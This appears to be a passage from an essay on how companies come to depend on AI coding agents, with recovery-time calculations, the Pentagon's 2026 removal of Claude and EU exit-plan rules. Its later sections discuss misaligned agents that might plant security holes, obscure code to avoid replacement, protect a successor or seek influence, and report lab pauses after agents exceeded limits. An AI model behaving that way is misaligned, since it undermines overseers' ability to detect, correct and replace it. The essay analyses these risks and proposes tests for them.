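Relying on agents resembles outsourcing in that good service makes the loss of in-house capability hard to notice. HMRC's systems became more reliable during the years when it depended too much on its suppliers, and a company whose agents repair every fault has just as little reason to check what its engineers could do alone. Bainbridge's warning about later generations of plant operators also applies to both, since the successors of the wholesaler's two managers may never become good supervisors.

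Relying on AI agents differs most from outsourcing to people when an organization wants the work back. HMRC and GM could hire the people who had been running their systems, whereas a company whose AI model has been withdrawn has no such people to hire. It can recruit experienced programmers from elsewhere, but they will have to learn its system from the code and records, and there will be fewer of them if other companies have also stopped training beginners.

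But changing suppliers may be easier with agents. Capgemini's advantage came from 18 years of experience held by its staff. Another provider's agent can start from its predecessor's code, notes and logs if the company owns them, and nobody has to recruit the old supplier's employees.

A company that uses agents may keep its engineers, whereas outsourcing often moves them to the contractor. Engineers who stay still know the customers and the business, and they can practice on the company's own systems whenever it gives them time. HMRC lacked this advantage, but a company keeps it only as long as it goes on paying people for work that its agents could do faster.

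## When removing an AI system becomes practically impossible

Removing an AI system is practically impossible when restoring its function without it would take longer, or cost more, than the organization can bear. A company can prepare for removal by paying engineers to do work its agents could do faster, but it recovers that money only if it one day has to manage without the agents. How many engineers it needs depends on how long they would take to restore what the agents did.

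On this definition, the organization could still remove the system, but doing so might ruin the organization. Whether removal is practically impossible also depends on whether people or another AI system would take over.

### Switching a system off and living without it

Suppose a European payments company uses agents to maintain its software. An administrator can cancel the agents' access in seconds, and customers' payments will keep going through, because the software runs without them. But the company loses its means of changing the software, which becomes a problem at the next serious fault or change in the card networks' rules. Removing an agent that does the daily work itself, like the one handling the wholesaler's supplier exceptions, causes problems much sooner, because unanswered claims pile up the same morning.

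*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organization that still has legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but finds it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Fallback systems, staff who still have the skills to do the work, and tested transition procedures make it easier to stop using the system.

In 2026, the US Department of Defense had to remove an AI system it relied on. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months from 27 February to stop using the company's products. In March, Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts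 and workflows that its developers had built with Claude Code. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for military use could take 12 to 18 months.

The Defense Department took a little over seven months to stop using Anthropic's products, missing its deadline. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the classified work would soon be off the company's models. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, took the missed deadline as a sign that such systems are "not just plug and play". But technical difficulty may explain only part of the delay. Some users had delayed switching because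 they preferred Claude or expected the dispute to end, and an appeals court upheld the ban only on 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

The department also removed Claude under favorable conditions, because it could keep using the model, including in military operations against Iran, while it signed contracts with other AI companies. An organization cannot do this if the provider withdraws the system overnight or if the system is too dangerous to leave running.

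### Calculating the recovery time

A rough calculation shows whether an organization could manage:

recovery time = critical lines nobody understands ÷ (engineers × lines each comes to understand per day) + time to rebuild memory and workflows

Removal is practically impossible if the result is longer than the organization can wait. Suppose the payments company has 1.2 million lines of critical code that nobody on its staff understands. It can wait 90 working days, because the card networks' next compulsory changes are about four months away. Each engineer can come to understand 500 lines a day. The company also needs 20 days to recover what it can from the agents' notes and reassign the jobs and permissions the agents managed.

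| Who does the work | Lines understood per day | Days to understand the code | Days in total | Within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 engineers | 20,000 | 60 | 80 | Yes |
| 8 engineers | 4,000 | 300 | 320 | No |
| 8 engineers, made five times faster by another AI they trust | 20,000 | 60 | 80 | Yes |

The 500 lines a day and the fivefold speed-up are assumptions, but the method works with any figures.

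Without AI, the company needs at least 35 engineers to finish in time, because 1,200,000 ÷ (500 × 70) is a little over 34. With the other AI it needs seven, so its eight engineers leave almost no margin. If two resign, the remaining six need 80 days for the code and 100 days in total.

Without AI, a team of forty engineers and a team of eight would each need 2,400 engineer-days to do the work. The smaller team fails because it would take too long, and hiring may not solve this. If the company needs 60 days to recruit 32 more engineers, the original eight will have covered 240,000 lines by then. The enlarged team will need another 48 days for the rest, for a total of 108 days, even if the recruits learn at full speed from their first day.

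With another AI that they trust, the eight engineers can do without the system they removed, but they still cannot do without AI.

### Changing the assumptions

Small changes can reverse the answers:

| Change | Days to understand the code | Days in total | Within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 engineers learn 250 lines a day each | 120 | 140 | No |
| The other AI makes 8 engineers three times faster | 100 | 120 | No |
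| The other AI makes them five times faster, but not at a tenth of the work | 84 | 104 | No |
| The other AI shares the fault, so 8 engineers work without it | 300 | 320 | No |
| 8 engineers work without AI, but already understand all but 240,000 lines | 60 | 80 | Yes |

The slower rate in the first row is realistic, since Morgan Stanley's estimate for old code works out to about 250 lines per eight-hour day. The tenth of the work in the third row might be phoning banks and reading contracts to find out why a rule exists. That work takes 30 days however quickly the AI reads code.

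Whether the other AI shares the fault depends on why the company removed the first one. If the first provider went bankrupt, its competitors' models are as trustworthy as before. If the first model had been planting security holes in the code, the company would need to know whether the second does the same, or overlooks the holes when it explains the code. Even another provider's model might share the fault if it learned from similar data or from the first model's output. The engineers could still use a model they don't fully trust and check its explanations against the code. If the checking leaves them only twice as fast as they would be alone, they need 170 days in total.

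The calculation also assumes that engineers can divide up their understanding of the system with no limit on how much each can remember. Forty engineers would have to learn 30,000 lines each, but eight would have to learn 150,000 each. An AI may help the eight read that much in 60 days, but it does not increase how much they can remember, so the two teams would probably not understand the system equally well at the end.

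Nor does a tolerance of 90 days mean that nothing will go wrong in the meantime. Suppose a fault that needs immediate repair occurs at random, on average once every 30 working days. The chance of getting through t days without one is:

chance of no urgent fault = e^(−t/30)

The chance of going 80 days without an urgent fault is about 7%. The company can improve its odds by having engineers learn the code that moves money first. If this code has 200,000 lines, forty engineers can learn it in ten days, with a 72% chance that no urgent fault comes before they finish. Eight engineers without AI need 50 days, which lowers the chance to 19%.

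### How a company passes the limit without noticing

Three years earlier, the payments company might have had 40 engineers and 200,000 critical lines of code that nobody understood. The engineers could have learned those lines in ten days, for a total recovery time of 30 days. Over the next two years the agents work well, so the company does not replace 20 engineers who leave, and the critical code that nobody understands grows to 800,000 lines. The recovery time more than triples, to 100 days, because half as many engineers would have four times as much code to learn. Customers notice nothing, and the monthly reports show faster delivery at a lower cost.

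Each decision along the way may be sensible. Keeping the 32 engineers that the company eventually does without would cost $6.4 million a year, at $200,000 each. If the company has a 5% chance each year of suddenly losing its agents, and the engineers would be useful only then, they are worth keeping only if they would prevent a loss of more than $128 million. But probably nobody does this calculation. One manager leaves a post unfilled, another lets agents merge routine changes, and neither is responsible for the recovery time.

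*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models a similar process, starting from Brian Arthur's theory that technologies become entrenched because they grow more rewarding as more people adopt them. In the paper's model, AI saves each user effort, but beyond a certain level of adoption its results get worse because errors spread and people become less able to recognize them. Each person can still gain by delegating even when the group as a whole loses.

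Returning to unaided work can also be harder than giving it up. Suppose an engineer's work is worth $100 an hour by hand and $105 with an agent, so she switches. If her unaided skill then fades until her work by hand is worth $70, she will be better off keeping the agent even if it deteriorates until her work with it is worth only $71. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models this effect across a population. In the model, a temporary advantage for AI can lock everyone into using it if the advantage lasts long enough, and this takes less time when skills fade faster. Two populations with the same use of AI and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on whether the people who still work without AI are the experts.

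Both papers are theoretical and don't measure how fast companies approach such a point. But if the second model applies to companies, engineers' average skill is a poor warning sign. A better sign would be whether the payments company still has a few people who regularly change critical code by hand.

A trial without agents would give the company a measured rate for its calculation. If its eight engineers take ten days to learn a component of 20,000 lines and make a change to it, each learns 250 lines a day, half the assumed rate. Companies have little reason to run such a trial while the agents work well, since it delays other projects and may produce an unwelcome result.

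### The European Union's exit-strategy rule

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks, insurers and payments companies to plan how they would leave a supplier whose technology service supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to end the contract without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

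Other parts of the law make leaving easier. Before signing a contract, the firm must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace. The contract must include an adequate transition period during which the provider keeps the service running. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) also requires a separate exit plan for each such contract. The plan must be "realistic, feasible" and take account of unexpected termination. Firms must also retain enough skill to oversee the provider.

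DORA sets no general time limit, but it requires the firm to show that it can leave, which is the right kind of standard for AI agents. It would still leave several gaps for the payments company. A tested plan to move to another provider's AI would probably satisfy the rule, even though the eight engineers would need 320 days if they had no AI. Overseeing a provider also takes less skill than taking over its work, as HMRC found with Capgemini. A transition period doesn't help if the company cannot trust the old system for another day. And the exit rule would not apply if the company decided that a coding agent is merely a tool for its programmers and does not support a critical function.

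Banks that are required to be able to leave an outsourcing provider may still find it difficult to do so. The European Central Bank's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025), which uses banks' own records, reports that 82% of the critical functions they had outsourced to external providers at the end of 2023 were difficult or impossible to move to another provider, up from 80% a year earlier. Of that 82%, 95% would also have been difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. Both options were therefore difficult or impossible for about 78% of the functions (0.82 × 0.95). These figures predate the application of DORA and do not separate "difficult" from "impossible".

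Regulators can also, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of services from technology companies designated as critical to the sector. In December 2026 there were 19 such companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but none that mainly sold AI, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Officials expected one to be added. Firms need exit plans whether or not their provider is designated, but an order to suspend a widely used model would make many firms carry out their plans at the same time.

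### AI agents compared with older dependencies

| | AI agents | COBOL systems | Outsourced work | Unowned spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the dependence builds up | Months to a few years | Decades | Several years | Months or years, one file at a time |
| Can people read what they depend on? | The code and most notes, but not the model's weights | Yes, with training | Yes, if they have access to the code | Yes, once they find the file |
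| Who else could maintain it? | Other providers' agents, or engineers given enough time | A shrinking number of specialists, and now agents | Other contractors, after a long handover | Most people who know spreadsheets |
| Could every maintainer disappear at once? | Yes, if they all run on one provider's models | Unlikely, since people retire one by one | Possible, but the customer may be able to hire the contractor's staff | The only one has often already left |
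| Can the maintainer act on its own? | Yes, within its permissions and sometimes around them | Yes, but as employees whom managers can question | Yes, and the contractor has its own interests | Nobody maintains it, and the file only calculates |

AI agents compare well in several rows. Their code is usually easier to read than assembly language from the 1960s, and more candidates could replace them than could replace two retiring COBOL programmers. Agents compare worst in the rows on speed and simultaneous loss. The IRS had half a century to notice that it depended on the Individual Master File. The firm that He and colleagues studied went from setting a target to 90% AI-labelled pull requests in ten months.

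Many organizations can also lose their agents at the same time. The ECB warned in November 2026 that AI could expose financial firms to the same risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). If 100 companies like the one in the example lost their agents in the same week, they would together want to hire 3,200 engineers. Each company's exit plan might be reasonable and still fail, because all the plans depend on hiring the same engineers or on the same rival provider having enough spare computers.

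The last row of the table separates AI agents and contractors from the other two cases. Unlike a spreadsheet, a contractor can resist being replaced, as Capgemini did when it refused to hand over HMRC's services early because refusing suited its business. An AI agent could also affect its own replacement, since it writes the code and notes that a successor would inherit.

### The case that AI weakens lock-in

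Companies have long been stuck with software they could not afford to replace. A company that runs its accounts on a large commercial package may have spent years adapting its procedures to fit it, and has no right to take the code elsewhere. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that AI makes building such software in-house more attractive. The company then depends on an AI provider, but it owns the code, the data and the business rules. It can move that code, and several providers offer models of comparable ability, so the paper considers this dependence generally less binding than dependence on a software vendor.

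Agents also reduce the work of switching, such as when a bank replaces its COBOL. A contractor with 18 years of experience on a system would have less bargaining power if an agent could learn much of that system from its code and logs in a week.

On this view, the eight engineers in the example would now need 80 days to take over 1.2 million unfamiliar lines of code, compared with 320 days in 2020. If three providers sell suitable agents and each has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance of losing all three is 1 in 1,000. That figure assumes that the providers fail independently, but a shared fault or a government order could make all three unavailable at once.

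### The case that AI makes lock-in worse

A company gains little from owning code it cannot change. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) distinguishes dependence on a software system or on the computers that run it from dependence on the means of producing software. A company that fits its development methods, tests, knowledge bases and staff skills to one AI model or platform has what the paper calls "software production lock-in". Even if it copied every file to another company's machines, it would still have to rebuild the process that made them.

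A few companies control the most capable models because training them takes enormous computing power and rare skills. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) argues that this leaves customers with less choice and less bargaining power, and that a single failure could spread through health care, finance and retail at the same time. Competition between three or four providers makes it easier for a customer to leave any one of them, but not to leave all of them.

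The same agents that make switching faster also increase the amount of code a company has to understand and reduce the number of engineers it employs to do so. In the example, unexplained code grew sixfold, from 200,000 to 1.2 million lines, while the number of engineers fell from 40 to eight. Together these changes would have made learning the code take 30 times as long. The other AI made it five times faster, so the time still rose from ten days to 60.

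A company that used agents without letting its unexplained code grow or its staff shrink would get the faster recovery without the added work. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* is therefore persuasive about leaving one provider, as long as the company keeps its own records and another provider has a model the company can trust. For leaving AI altogether, however, the payments company's figure has risen from ten days to 300, and only more engineers, or engineers who already know more of the code, will reduce it.

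## What changes if the AI system is misaligned

The payments company's 300 days matter most if it has to remove its agents because it no longer trusts them. The company became dependent on them by accepting code faster than its engineers could learn it and by leaving posts unfilled, which would have made it just as dependent on well-behaved agents. But a misaligned agent could gain from this dependence even if it had done nothing to create it, because the company would be slower to notice misbehavior and act on it.

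The argument depends on five claims, and the evidence gets weaker as it goes on:

| Claim | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence builds up without any intention on the AI's part | People accept work faster than they learn it, or stop practicing | Fairly good for code, from one firm's review records and small experiments |
| Dependence makes it costly to act on signs of misbehavior | Replacing the system is slow or expensive | Some, from the Defense Department's removal of Claude and from outsourcing |
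| Dependence makes those signs harder to find | Fewer people can tell a wrong result from a right one | Indirect |
| A misaligned system gains from dependence it did not create | Staying in use serves its aims | None from real organizations, but it follows if the claims above hold |
| A misaligned system adds to the dependence on purpose | It can also predict which choices will make it harder to replace, and hide them | No known case in a deployed agent |

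### How much suspicion is enough?

Suppose the payments company suspects that its agent is planting security holes. If removal would prevent the whole loss, the company should remove the agent when:

probability that the agent is misaligned × loss from keeping it > cost of removing it

If a misaligned agent would cost the company $100 million and removing it costs $5 million, the company should remove it once it thinks the chance of misalignment is above 5%. If the company has come to depend on the agent so much that removal costs $60 million, it has reason to wait until the chance exceeds 60%. Where it would once have stopped using the agent over a suspicious log, it now only investigates. The company would act sooner if it also counted its customers' losses.

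People who like the agent may delay replacing it even longer. Some Defense Department users put off replacing Claude because they preferred it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines something similar across a whole society, where people whose livelihoods depend on AI form a bloc that defends it. An AI system with such defenders would not need to resist its own removal.

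The company may also have less evidence to act on. People reviewed a shrinking share of changes at the firm studied by He and colleagues, and participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues missed more planted errors in generated code than in their own. The researchers didn't try to exploit anyone's habits when they planted those errors, but a misaligned agent could put a security hole where people rarely look. AI reviewers partly make up for this because they can read every line. They may find more problems than people used to, but someone still has to judge whether their reports are right.

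### Christiano's account of influence-seeking systems

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the best-known version of the argument that dependence on an AI system can change its behavior. He starts with training, which tries many variations of a model and keeps those that score well. A variation that seeks influence for itself would also score well if it understood its situation, because performing well is a way to get more influence. Testing for good behavior may not remove this variation, since behaving well during tests also helps it gain influence.

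Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such a system. He worries because many different goals give a system reasons to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes a model gradually, so a model might acquire roughly the right goals before it is capable enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

At first, an influence-seeking system would make itself useful and look harmless. Misbehavior would probably get it removed until people "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. After that, the system might gain more from a breakdown than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano thinks the breakdown would most likely come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Preparing for it would require a large and expensive effort to reduce dependence,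 which people may not make without a clear warning. If they fix small failures promptly, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them.

The payments company is far from meeting Christiano's condition. Its provider could still switch the model off, and its customers could pay through other companies. The condition requires many organizations to be unable to recover at the same time, and their AI systems to fail or misbehave together. A commenter on Christiano's post objects that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. Another replies that a system might still prefer a catastrophe if it expected that people would otherwise take back its influence. Current systems provide little evidence for either view.

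### Losing influence without an AI that seeks it

In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if AI improves gradually and no system tries to take over. They call this "gradual disempowerment". People influence economies, cultures and governments partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because institutions need their work. A government that relies on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to look after them, and it struggles to carry out orders they refuse to follow. As AI replaces human labor and thinking, both kinds of influence can weaken.

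The same could happen on a small scale at the payments company. When it had 40 engineers, some might have refused to write code that hid a fee from customers, out of conscience or to protect their reputations. Now managers can have an agent write it, and the remaining eight engineers may not notice. Customers would lose even if the agent were aligned with the managers who gave it the task.

A direct reply, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, argues that such pressures could take power from most people but probably not from everyone. People would still own companies and collect the profits after wages disappeared, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The reply argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few people with extreme power. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times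 less likely than either of those outcomes. It also argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish or incompetent.

The reply adds that when problems develop gradually, people have time to respond and powerful AI to help them. The payments company had time but did not use it, because its monthly reports showed no problem. If anyone had asked for the recovery time, a well-aligned agent could have calculated it and warned the company, but a misaligned one could have understated it, and fewer people would have been able to check. Having time and AI help is therefore much less reassuring if the AI is severely misaligned, as the reply acknowledges.

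Jedlička instead criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes disempowerment worse but little that would slow it down, such as protest and political conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. These examples make a smooth decline in human influence seem less likely. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, so workers have less bargaining power if AI can do their jobs, which is also when they most want to use it.

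### The view of AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organizations adopt new technology more slowly than researchers invent it. They expect people and organizations to stay mostly in control, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025), they would shift effort from aligning models to making whole systems safe, much as cybersecurity teams keep finding and fixing particular weaknesses.

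Restricting what an agent can do has the large advantage that it can work whatever the agent's aims are. For example, an agent might need approval to change live payments and be unable to alter the record of its actions. Google already restricts some of its agents in this way. But organizations have to keep such controls in place, and StrongDM deliberately gave up human review of its code. Adoption can also be fast, as it was at the firm that He and colleagues studied, although programming at one firm is weak evidence of how fast a whole economy will change.

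People whose job is to control AI need to understand what it is doing. Bainbridge's plant operators officially remained in charge while they lost the practice they needed to take over. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is more convincing when an organization's engineers still repair the system themselves than when they only approve repairs.

Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), discusses how society can become more resilient without drastic government measures, and why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. A payments company that keeps enough engineers to maintain its critical code is more resilient to both a misaligned agent and a bankrupt provider. People who disagree about misalignment can therefore agree on some preparations.

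### Why obscure code is weak evidence of intent

No published case seems to show a deployed agent making code or records obscure to keep itself in use. Agents have taken unauthorized actions, but an agent that breaks a rule to finish a task may have no aim beyond finishing it.

Such a case would also be hard to recognize. A misaligned agent at the payments company might spread a fee rule over six files, leave the reason for a limit out of its notes, or build a tool that only its own harness can run, but well-intentioned agents and people do these things too. Training may reward an agent for passing tests but not for writing code that people can follow, and an agent told to finish by Monday may copy an old block of code instead of reorganizing it.

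In SlopCodeBench, agents' code became more tangled in 77% of runs. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent is deliberately obscuring the code, and that the code would certainly become more tangled if so. If ordinary agents produce the same result 77% of the time, then after seeing it the company should believe:

probability of deliberate obscurity = (0.01 × 1) ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.77) ≈ 1.3%

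The tangled code has raised its suspicion from 1% to 1.3%, far too little to justify even a cheap removal in the earlier example.

A pattern across many companies could also wrongly suggest that agents had planned to become hard to replace. Suppose 50 companies use agents that keep clear records and 50 use agents that keep obscure ones, and none of the agents planned this. Each year, 40% of the companies with clear records switch to a cheaper system, but only 10% of the others do, because switching is harder for them. After three years, about 11 companies with clear records still use their original agents, compared with 36 with obscure records, so more than three-quarters of the original agents still in use are hard to replace.

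To test whether an agent keeps a system obscure to avoid being replaced, researchers could vary whether obscurity would help it. They could ask copies of the agent to write handoff notes for the same system, telling half that the company has already decided to replace them and the other half that it will decide after seeing whether a successor can use the notes. If the second group's notes were consistently worse, the most obvious innocent explanations would not fit, because both groups had the same work and knew they could be replaced. If both groups wrote poor notes, the agents might only have learned from people who write careless notes before leaving a job.

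Logs of the agent's reasoning might also mention the aim, but the agent could still have it if they don't. In a real company, the strongest evidence might be a clear private copy of a record that the agent had given its users in garbled form, because haste would hardly explain why the agent kept a better version for itself.

### Would an agent protect its successor?

The usual replacement for a model is a newer version from the same provider, so an agent could make its provider hard to leave and still lose its own place. Whether it would have any reason to do this depends on its aims:

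- An agent that wanted its provider to win more business would gain if its successor kept the customer.
- An agent that wanted to keep running itself would have reason to obstruct its successor as much as a rival.
- An agent that wanted only a high score on its current task would have no stake in what came next.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) examines a danger that depends partly on AI systems making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives. An agent protecting its successor would need plans that extended beyond its own retirement, and it would have to expect the successor to share its aims. That expectation might be reasonable if the aims came from training methods that the provider still used, but less so if they were an accident of one training run or if the provider had discovered them and was trying to remove them.

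The agent would have practical difficulties too. Studies have found that some models work better with their own notes and code, but have not found that models write in a private language only their successors can read. An agent could more easily produce so much code that people cannot learn it in time. The customer would then need AI agents to maintain the code, but a competitor's agent could also read it, so the provider might still lose the customer.

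### The laboratories' pauses in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work when their own AI agents acted outside the limits set for them. They did this even though AI writes most of the code at both companies, according to the companies or their engineers.

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI went further and paused other training and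 evaluation of its most capable models, as well as uses in which they operate tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

These pauses are good evidence that a developer whose code comes mostly from AI can still stop its strongest models. They also happened under strong competition, when each week of delay was a serious disadvantage. OpenAI's September pause appears to have covered coding with its most capable models, so the company was apparently willing to do without them for some of its own work.

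But neither company has said that it stopped using all its coding agents or that people took over the agents' work. Older models could still write and repair code. A training pause delays a future model, whereas the payments company would lose its means of changing a service that people use every day. Unlike most of their customers, the developers also hold their models' weights and employ many of the people who understand those models best.

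The companies had also been able to detect the agents' actions, so the pauses do not show how a developer would respond to a weaker suspicion, such as a 10% chance that a model had been hiding faults in its code for a year. To investigate without relying on the suspect model, the developer would need either people who could read the code or another AI system that it had good reason to trust.
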